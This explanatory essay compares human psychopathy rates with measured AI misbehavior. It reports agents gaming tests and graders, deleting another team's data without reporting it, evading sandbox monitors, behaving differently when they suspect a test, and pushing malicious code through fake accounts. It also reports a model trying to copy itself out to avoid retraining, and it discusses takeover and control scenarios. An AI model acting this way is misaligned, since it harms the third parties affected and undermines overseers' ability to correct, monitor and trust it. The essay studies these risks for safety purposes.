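Neither man could have launched a missile alone. For American land-based missiles, Abrams explains, four officers in two separate control centers each had to decide to launch even after the authorization code had arrived, and any other center could send a command to stop it. Such rules work without anyone knowing which officers are dangerous. If 1% of officers would misuse the weapons and the air force assigned them at random, the chance that all four in a group would do so is

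$$0.01^4=10^{-8},$$

or one in 100 million. Screening then becomes more useful as well, because halving each officer's risk divides the joint risk by 16.

The calculation is right only if the officers fail independently, an assumption that is also weak for copies of one AI model. People who work together can persuade or frighten one another, and a shared false belief would mislead all four at once. Submarines were more exposed to such joint failures in 1991 because their missiles had no electronic locks requiring an outside code, so the captain and several officers could physically launch them without permission. Abrams writes that the navy could not have stopped a determined crew.

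Every layer can also fail through carelessness. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Inspection Report* found that managers in a sister program had not properly checked staff members' eligibility before assigning them to missions. As a result, an agent the program had suspended got into a nuclear weapons storage area. The inspectors did not confirm allegations of sabotage or a blatant cover-up.

The precautions also have drawbacks. Before 2016, Air Force guards had to satisfy two overlapping reliability programs, and the service ran short of people who qualified under both. Inspectors at nuclear units cited trivial faults, such as a form filled out in the wrong color ink. An official review found that units were preparing for inspections instead of making sure their people were reliable.

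American practice suggests that where one person could do enormous harm, a society won't accept the ordinary rate of failure. It selects people more carefully, keeps monitoring them and makes sure that no one can act alone. But these precautions are not universal. When Abrams wrote, Britain gave its nuclear weapons personnel only the normal checks for military service. Companies rarely test future executives for psychopathic traits, partly because they fear lawsuits. The American program also doesn't cover the president, who is screened only by an election and can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

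## How often current AI systems misbehave in tests

The closest thing to a base rate of misbehavior for AI systems comes from tests in which researchers give a model a task, leave it some way to cheat, and count how often it cheats. Most of these tests use agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Researchers can give the same model the same chance to cheat hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a person.

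### Cheating, and leaving the sandbox

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks covers reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in its setup or grading. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios that it describes as ordinary tasks. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each model attempts each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

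The tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates, among others:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
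| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. The second model's cheating would be much harder to predict, whereas the first would have a single problem that its developer could look for and perhaps fix.

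The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a different kind of test in 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes AISI's tasks, in which a model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted it as cheating if the model went outside the scope set by the rules, for instance by looking up the solution online or attacking the software that ran the test. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat, but all five tried. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Another AI model counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats the results as minimums. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI suspects that training details matter more than capability.

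AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI asked the models to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because AISI asked for the escapes, the 45% measures how well the model can evade a monitor rather than how often it would choose to do so unasked.

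### Why 0.8% is not comparable to 1%

The best model on Gray Swan's list cheats in about 1% of runs, and about 1% of adults count as psychopathic on the stricter tests. This does not mean that the model is about as well socialized as people are.

The psychopathy figure is a share of people, whereas the cheating figure is a share of runs. If 1% of the acts in a population are bad, 1% of the people might always behave badly, or everyone might behave badly 1% of the time. The second case is closer to that of an AI model, since every run uses the same trained system. Counting the models that ever fail isn't useful, because all 20 models in Gray Swan's test failed at least once. Counting the people who have ever broken the law has the same problem, since more than 90% of teenage males admit to having done so. The lost wallet study is a better human comparison, although Cohn and his colleagues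 tempted each person only once.

A small share of runs can also matter a lot to someone who uses the same agent every day. If the runs are independent, the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats at least once in 100 tasks like Gray Swan's is

$$1-(1-0.008)^{100}\approx 55\%.$$

For Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1% a run, it is more than 98%.

The rates also depend on how strongly the testers tempt the model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a finding by the testing organization METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts (records of runs) for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and found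 four. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for one of them.

Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, which makes it one in 2.3 million. Three of the four had turned up in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. None of these figures is wrong, but each answers a different question. (All of them could be too low, since the first search missed a case and the second relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts.)

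Turning a test result into a rate for everyday use requires knowing how often everyday work offers similar temptations, which neither Gray Swan's test nor AISI's measures. A model that cheats in 4.1% of tempting runs would cheat in about four tasks in 100,000 if one task in 1,000 offers such a temptation, and in about four in 1,000 if one in ten does.

Even a perfectly measured cheating rate would not measure callousness. An agent that writes code to fool a faulty test resembles a student who copies an answer, and most such students are not psychopaths. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. It also found that models often described their actions as allowed, and thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The agent that deleted another team's file did something worse, because it harmed someone else. Gray Swan's score weights both kinds of cheating equally.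 In this respect it is more like a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, which also depends mostly on conduct, than a psychopathy score.

### Models that suspect a test

Kochanska and Aksan learned which children had internalized a rule by watching what they did when no adult was in the room. Testers of AI models have trouble doing the same, because the models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

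Some algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *s* its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and *n* its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$m=qs+(1-q)n.$$

Suppose that *q* is 96% and, purely for illustration, that *m* is 3%. If suspicion makes no difference, the model would also misbehave 3% of the time in real use. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the misbehavior comes from the other 4% of runs, and *n* is 0.03/0.04, or 75%. The test would give the same result for both models. The example is deliberately extreme, since a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and act no differently.

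A stricter count gives a lower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which meant that the model's suspicion that it was being tested was connected to a particular choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. With *q* at 43%, the worst case in the example above falls from 75% to 5.3%. However, cheema finds the wording of the results confusing, and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

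A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. If it behaves better, as a driver slows down on seeing a police car, it will look safer in tests than it is. But if it thinks nothing around it is real, it may take fewer precautions, and tests will then exaggerate the danger. MIRI describes a case in which suspicion led to worse conduct. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

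XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but that they disagree on whether its successors behave better because of their training or because they notice tests more often. Comparing runs in which the models show signs of suspecting a test with runs in which they don't would help a little, although the scenarios that arouse suspicion probably differ in other ways too.

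### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

An incident in July 2026 bears on the difference between knowing a value and acting on it. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organizations, though nobody was harmed. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

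In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behavior to a lesser degree.

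This looks a lot like the knowing without caring that researchers describe in psychopaths, but the resemblance may be partly superficial. A direct question draws the model's attention to the harm, and the task itself may not have done so. A surgeon who forgets a swab inside a patient still knows that swabs are dangerous there. In AISI's cheating tests, models often cheated without reasoning about it at all, which is some evidence that they overlooked the problem. But in some runs a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, so in many cases they either didn't know it was wrong or didn't say so.

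A value has been transmitted only if it guides conduct, and the value of not harming outsiders often failed to guide Mythos 5's conduct, whatever the reason. The excuse that the victims were simulated changes little. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right when the model has such poor grounds for the belief, because a model that reaches convenient conclusions in a test could reach them elsewhere.

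### How cheating spreads between agents

All the rates so far come from tests of agents working alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that tested whether one agent's cheating affects the others. The study's 20,111 "agents" are working sessions of a few models, so this number is again a count of runs.

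Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so that correct code always failed. The instructions said not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed properly. In most experiments, the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

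The record might encourage cheating by making it seem permitted, or simply by showing agents a method that works. Vaid's results support both explanations. When only the label changed, agents copied a cheat far more often if it was labelled "accepted". Cheating was also common when nobody had cheated yet but the instructions included a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 lone agents given that statement cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

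Models differed greatly in how easily they followed a bad example:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw one. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result may not hold in other settings.

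Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of copying than the gap between 94% and 4% in the experiments with planted records, where Vaid decided who saw a cheat. In the networks, neighbors may have cheated on some problems for the same reason without copying each other.

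Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate in the networks was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record had already labeled it as accepted.

The effect on an individual agent seems to be short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference mostly disappeared, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Moffitt's adolescence-limited offenders also copy the delinquents around them, but they remember what they did and may acquire a criminal record. A new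 session of a model has no memory or record of what happened before, unless somebody gives it the old conversation or trains the model on it.

The agents that cheated in a team were otherwise identical to the ones that behaved well alone. A low rate of misbehavior in single agents is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave. Failures within a team are also not independent, which affects any estimate of total risk.

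### Making a model callous on purpose

Cheating tests don't show whether an AI model can have anything like a callous personality. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such a personality in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They worked with three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a taste for calculated manipulation). They measured these traits as matters of degree, not as clinical diagnoses.

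The researchers first tested 318 people online. Participants filled in a questionnaire about empathy and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire that measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They also played gambling games, judged 20 moral dilemmas, and did a task in which they could earn more by lying to someone at that person's expense. The trait that best connected the three dark traits was "affective dissonance", which includes enjoying other people's pain.

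The researchers then fine-tuned several leading language models, giving the finished models a little extra training on a narrow set of examples from established psychological questionnaires that measure these traits. After training on as few as 36 items, the models took the Short Dark Triad and some of the written tasks from the first study. Their answers had shifted significantly on several measures, in patterns that closely resembled those of people with strong dark traits. The answers also shifted on tasks that weren't in the training examples, so the models hadn't just memorized replies.

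This result suggests that the good behavior of these models is easier to undo than a person's, since copying out 36 callous statements would not change an adult's character. Lulla and colleagues think the fine-tuning activates personas that the models already contain. The result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a callous model, because the researchers set out to make one. The comparison with people is also loose, because it matches patterns of answers, and neither the human volunteers nor the models had to show what they would do to a real victim.

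A model's description of itself can be a poor guide even to its other answers. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified particular features of Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it. When they chose features by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", the model described itself as darker but made the same choices as before in invented situations. When they chose features that distinguished its replies in a ruthless role from those in a kind one, its choices changed too. On a five-point scale, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People with strong dark traits show much the same combination. But the model didn't become any more willing to deceive, whereas in people, lying and conning are among the standard signs of psychopathy.

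Berg and Lulla report that the features shifted the model's choices by 10.62 standard deviations. That is very large by the standards of psychology, and 18 times the 0.59 gap in dangerousness that Gillespie and colleagues found between more and less psychopathic people. Yet the score moved only from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. The standard deviation here is only about 0.07 because it measures how much the model's answers varied over five runs, and a model answers the same questions in nearly the same way each time. In the studies of people, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.

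## Whether a human failure rate would be acceptable in powerful AI systems

The cheating rates of current AI models are the percentage of runs in which a model cheats, so they can't show what share of future, more powerful systems would turn out ruthless. The human rate of roughly 1% is a fair guess for that share only if whatever makes most people decent would also work on machines.

### Whether the human rate carries over

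Byrnes thinks a human failure rate would not be acceptable. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He sees only two plausible explanations for how such a system could find the actions needed to found a company or a new science. One is imitation, in which developers train the system to predict what a skilled person would do, and it then does the same. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has a goal and searches for actions that will achieve it. Programs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, work mainly in the second way. Nothing in such a search rules out fraud or cruelty unless the programmers add it, so a system with the goal of making people happy might drug them by force.

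Language models pick up some decency by imitating human writing, because most of the people who wrote it are decent. Byrnes credits this imitation for the mild behavior of today's models, but he doesn't expect that behavior to last. He thinks imitation alone can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so developers who want superintelligence will have to turn to systems that choose actions for their expected consequences.

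Byrnes illustrates this with a sealed box of millions of language models that someone opens after the equivalent of thousands of years. For the models to have invented whole new sciences, as humanity has since the Stone Age, they would have had to keep learning from their own ideas, with some way to sort the good ones from the bad. Byrnes thinks the ideas could be sorted only by their results, and that over the centuries this process would erase whatever the models had learned from people.

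Most humans pursue goals without becoming ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that this is because the brain has an inborn "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when someone they are with seems pleased with them. It also works when they only imagine what their friends or heroes would think, which is why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks this reward is weak in sociopaths, and he says nobody yet knows how to build it into a goal-driven AI.

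If Byrnes is right, the 1% figure measures how often an inherited human mechanism fails, so it doesn't apply to AI systems built without that mechanism. He expects 100% of superintelligences to be ruthless. The twin studies give some support to his view of people, since lasting callousness seems to depend more on genes than on home environment. His view of AI is a forecast about what developers will build. He declines to say whether language models would still behave well if they became superintelligent, because he doesn't think they can.

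A commenter asked Byrnes what would change his mind. He answered that he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reward alone, with no imitation, and the model wasn't psychopathic.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters doubt that imitation and goal-seeking will stay so separate. One points out that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, so a model might become an effective goal-seeker while keeping the humanlike goals it started with. Another is hopeful about "character training", which is meant to give a model a stable, decent personality, and thinks that continued character training would more likely than not keep working. He adds that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

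Byrnes replies that a system learning on its own for a very long time needs some test of success to keep it on track, and that enough learning from that test would overwhelm its character. The commenter answers that developers could keep adding character training so that its share of the training never shrinks to nothing. That seems possible in principle, but developers would have to keep doing this even if it made their systems less effective than a competitor's, and nobody knows how large the share would need to be.

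Another commenter draws the opposite lesson from evolution. People did better if they seemed to be good allies, and most actually became good allies. If equally capable AIs check one another for deceit during training, similar pressure might have a similar result. The commenter also thinks faking affection is hard to keep up, and anyone who only pretended to care about his friends would eventually lose them.

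Byrnes says most people find lying emotionally rather than intellectually tiring, so a system without those emotions could lie easily. The managers with high psychopathy scores whom companies picked for leadership training fit his view, though there were few of them. He also thinks the comparison with evolution fails, because evolution selected the brain's reward system itself, whereas AI developers normally write the reward and let the system learn from it. This argument is weaker, because developers could start selecting among reward systems if they thought it would help.

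### Safe motives that aren't human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs anything like human kindness. Shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, he wrote a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible but doesn't think they are enough to cause a catastrophe. He argues that an AI would need almost perfect goals if it were going to remake the world according to them, but that an AI that follows instructions mainly needs to reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

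He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if one of the odd cases comes up in practice and leads it to do something terrible. Similarly, two people may disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched situations and still both be trustworthy in ordinary ones.

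Doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool an image classifier, but the classifier still recognizes most cats in photographs unlike those it was trained on. Recognizing a cat requires a less exact concept of cats than producing the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting a bad action is more like recognizing a cat, so a slightly wrong concept of what is bad will usually be good enough.

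He also argues that AI training has an advantage over evolution. Evolution couldn't make people value the spread of their genes directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harm" mean early in training, so developers can try to attach the models' motives to those concepts.

Carlsmith's argument changes what should count as a failure. An AI that cared about nobody might be a failure by human standards and still be safe, as long as it reliably refused to harm people.

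Carlsmith admits that such refusals could break down. An AI determined to reach a distant goal may find a harmful route that its rules don't quite forbid. It can also override a rule when enough is at stake, while an absolute rule might make it too cautious to be useful. The AI might also behave well in tests so that people will trust it later. He says that standards of reliability should be "radically higher" for AIs that might destroy the world than for image classifiers, and he calls relying on alien motives extremely scary. His essay gives good reasons to doubt that failure is certain, but it gives no reason to think the failure rate would be as low as 1%.

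### One failure in a hundred, many times over

Suppose the human rate does carry over, and each powerful AI system has a 1% chance of being ruthless. If *N* systems fail independently, the chance that at least one of them is ruthless is

$$1-0.99^N.$$

If each AI system independently has a 1% chance of being ruthless, the chance that at least one is ruthless is 63% for 100 systems and more than 99.9% for 1,000. If the systems are identical copies of one model and the flaw lies in that model, there is a 1% chance that every copy is ruthless and a 99% chance that none is, however many copies there are. This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. The expected number of ruthless systems among 1,000 is ten in either case.

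Which arrangement is worse depends on what a disaster requires. If a single ruthless system could cause one, a thousand different systems are far more dangerous than a thousand copies. If well-behaved systems can stop the others as long as they outnumber them, the copies are more dangerous:

| Number of systems | At least one ruthless, independent | At least half ruthless, independent | Either outcome, identical copies |
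|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 40 million | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | practically zero | 1% |

The real situation will likely fall between these extremes, with a few developers each running many copies of a model. If five equally popular models fail independently, the chance that at least one is ruthless is 4.9%, and the chance that three or more are is about one in 100,000. If one of the five does most of the world's work, the chance that most running copies are ruthless returns to about 1%.

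Different developers also use similar methods and data, so their models may share flaws. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of a flaw that makes all five models ruthless, and that separate flaws bring each model's total risk up to 1%. Compared with independent failures, the chance that at least one model is ruthless falls slightly, to 4.1%, but the chance that most are ruthless rises about 200-fold, to 0.2%. Even a small shared risk can therefore account for nearly all of the chance that most models are ruthless, and adding more models doesn't reduce that shared risk.

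Copies of one model can also fail separately, because they work on different tasks and an unusual situation may set off bad behavior in only a few of them. Carlsmith expects that if some copies went rogue this way, people could use the vast majority of the others to deal with the problem. But the others might have the same weakness, or might pick up the bad behavior, as agents did when they saw a teammate's cheating accepted.

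### How low the rate would have to be

For a single system, the highest acceptable failure rate follows from two other numbers:

$$\text{acceptable failure rate}=\frac{\text{tolerated chance of disaster}}{\text{chance that a failed system causes one}}.$$

If people will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over a given period, and a ruthless system would have a 10% chance of causing one in that period, at most one system in 100,000 can be ruthless. A rate of 1% would be 1,000 times too high. If there are 1,000 systems that could each fail independently, and any one of them could cause the disaster, the tolerated chance has to be divided among them, and the acceptable rate falls to about one in 100 million. Identical copies count as a single system here, but together they could probably do more harm than one copy.

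The same rule shows why people can tolerate a 1% rate of psychopathy among themselves. At that rate, about 60 million of the world's roughly six billion adults would be psychopathic. If the tolerated risk that one of them causes a global catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year, each can pose an average risk of at most about one in 60 billion a year. Nearly all of them have no means of causing one. For the few jobs that provide the means, such as handling nuclear weapons, countries like the United States screen and monitor people much more closely.

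Aviation engineers use a similar calculation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they generally aim for less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. They assume a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. European regulators plan to apply this limit to some electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American guidance on system safety, also uses an average probability per flight hour and treats major failures separately from hazardous and catastrophic ones.

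Nuclear regulators set different goals for an accident and for its worst consequences. A staff paper from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives a goal of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of running a reactor. According to the NRC (1998), a policy statement proposed a goal of no more than one large release of radioactive material in a million years, though NRC staff had trouble turning this into a workable guideline. If a reactor met both goals exactly, only one in 100 cases of core damage would lead to a large release. In the other 99, barriers such as the containment building would have to keep the failure from becoming a disaster.

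These figures are rates per hour or per year, while the 1% is a share of systems. To compare them, suppose that an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years and that a reactor runs for 60 years:

| Failure | Official or proposed figure | Chance over the system's life |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident from an aircraft system | 1 in 10 million per hour | 0.9% |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.6% |
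| Large radioactive release | 1 in a million per year | 0.006% |

A lifetime failure rate of nearly 1% is thus within both industries' targets, at least for their less extreme accidents. (The NRC calls the nuclear figures "goals", not limits, and its staff paper says they shouldn't decide individual licenses.) But an airliner crash kills hundreds of people at most, and core damage may kill nobody. If the tolerated chance shrinks in proportion to the number of people at risk, and the airliner carries 200, a system that could kill all eight billion people would be allowed a lifetime chance of about one in four billion of doing so. Many people would want an even lower figure for human extinction, since nobody would be left to recover.

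A strict limit could also be a mistake if AI reduces other dangers. An economist on Econlib (2016) answered Yudkowsky's worries by arguing that no species, including humanity, is automatically nice. He thought some AIs could well be dangerous, mainly because governments would deliberately build them that way, but found this no scarier than existing dangerous governments. He also thought a greater role for AI might make nuclear politics safer, given how much human error and passion have mattered there.

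On this view, the goal is to limit the total chance of disaster, including disasters that people would cause without AI. If nuclear war has a 0.5% chance each year, and AI halves that but adds a 0.1% annual chance of causing a disaster itself, the total falls to 0.35%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound. The comparison with governments is weaker, because a government depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse its orders, while a ruthless AI working through copies of itself might not need anyone's cooperation.

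### Whether the well-behaved could contain the rest

Whether a human failure rate would be acceptable depends largely on how often a ruthless system could cause a disaster. For people, that chance depends on how everyone else behaves. Byrnes thinks institutions work because about 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to expose and punish those who don't. That makes it possible for nearly all police officers and judges to be honest. He argues that laws alone can't achieve this, since a good constitution doesn't quickly make officials honest in a deeply corrupt country. He expects 0% of future AIs to care about norms, so any AIs used to guard against other AIs would need guarding too.

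Restraint also weakens faster than the failure rate rises. Suppose that a plot succeeds only if three randomly chosen colleagues keep quiet, and that only ruthless colleagues would. If 1% of colleagues are ruthless, one plot in a million succeeds. At 10% it is one in 1,000, at 50% one in eight, and at 100% every plot succeeds. The chance that a failed system causes a disaster therefore depends on how many of the others have failed. Byrnes accepts that if almost all AIs cared about norms, the pessimists would be the ones with a misleading picture.

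A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts suggests that even openly ruthless AIs might never gain control, because people and other AIs would learn not to deal with them. They could lie and steal, but they wouldn't become strong enough to beat a coalition that cooperates. Byrnes answers that a clever, ruthless AI would cooperate for as long as doing so served its interests, and nobody would recognize it unless they could read its mind. The commenter expects AIs to be able to infer a lot about one another's motives from behavior. That might protect AIs from one another, but people would probably be much worse at inferring AIs' motives.

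In an earlier essay, Carlsmith points out that people have never relied on everyone having the same values. Few people would trust a neighbor with absolute power over the universe, and people can live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from getting it. This suggests that developers should worry less about giving an AI perfect values and more about how much power any one system has. But a balance of power protects only those who have some power. If AIs that didn't care about people held nearly all of it, they could live peacefully with one another while treating humans badly.

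A reader of that essay thinks this fear would apply equally to newborn children, who also grow up with different values and slightly reduce everyone else's share of power. Yet he doubts that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. He therefore doubts that adding billions of AIs would be bad for people, unless the AIs were warlike or joined forces against humans. Those exceptions cover most of what the pessimists fear. Population growth has been tolerable partly because nearly all newcomers care about others and none is vastly more capable than the rest.

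Another commenter doubts that law would restrain capable AIs at all, since it barely restrains human sociopaths, who are much worse than such AIs at getting around it. He expects that if AIs ran a society and didn't care about people, humans would soon have the legal position of farm animals. His prediction is a guess, and he is too dismissive of law, because police and courts do stop many people. But they have never had to deal with offenders more capable than themselves.

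Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that trying to control AIs makes them more dangerous. If developers tell an intelligent system to share their values or be destroyed, it has a reason to hide its disagreement. This approach can work only if the system values its own survival and people keep a permanent advantage in information and force, which she thinks is impossible. She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus learned that its developer planned to retrain it in ways that conflicted with its values. In one setup, it tried to send out a copy of itself 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it hadn't been told about the new training.

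Sekatskaya instead proposes a social contract that would benefit both people and AIs. This could work for AIs about as powerful as people, since these AIs would have something to lose by breaking it. It offers little protection against a much stronger system with no concern for others, which could accept the benefits and break the contract when it no longer needed them.

### Testing, copying and retraining

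Parents can't raise the same child a thousand times and keep the best result, but AI developers can do something similar. They can test a model in thousands of situations, look at its internal activity, and delete it if they don't like what they find. Suppose that 1% of training runs produce a ruthless model, and that tests catch 90% of those without rejecting any good ones. The share of ruthless models among those that pass is

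$$\frac{0.01\times 0.1}{0.01\times 0.1+0.99}\approx 0.1\%.$$

That is a tenth of the human rate, but still 100 times the earlier example's limit of one ruthless system in 100,000. To meet that limit, the tests could miss only about one in every 1,000 ruthless models.

A commenter cites these advantages to Byrnes as a reason for hope, but Byrnes replies that if the training method always produces ruthless models, deleting one and starting again will produce another. The formula gives the same result. If every model is ruthless, every model that passes is too, however good the tests are. If half are ruthless and the tests catch 90% of them, about 9% of the models that pass are ruthless. Byrnes also warns against using the test results to retrain the model, since this could teach it to hide its thoughts from the test instead of changing them.

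Because a model can be copied, testers can run it many times. If it does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehavior under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs without misbehavior, which is feasible for a short task. But the result applies only to that model and to situations like those in the tests. A model may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and testers can't safely give it a real chance to seize power.

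Carlsmith hopes developers can narrow that gap by making an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it extensively at its new level before using it for anything risky. The AI would still face its first dangerous option at some point, but it wouldn't also be adjusting to new abilities.

Developers can also copy a model that turns out well, which no society can do with its most honest citizens. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines the equivalent of 10,000 trustworthy and highly competent researchers working at ten times human speed to make the next generation of AI safe. The first of these systems wouldn't need to pass the essay's "god emperor test", which requires an AI given absolute power to keep democratic institutions in charge. Most humans would fail it, including a seemingly kind college friend of the author's who said he would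 kill everyone and replace them with matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. The early AIs would only have to follow instructions on research tasks that take experts about a year, including building slightly better and more reliable successors.

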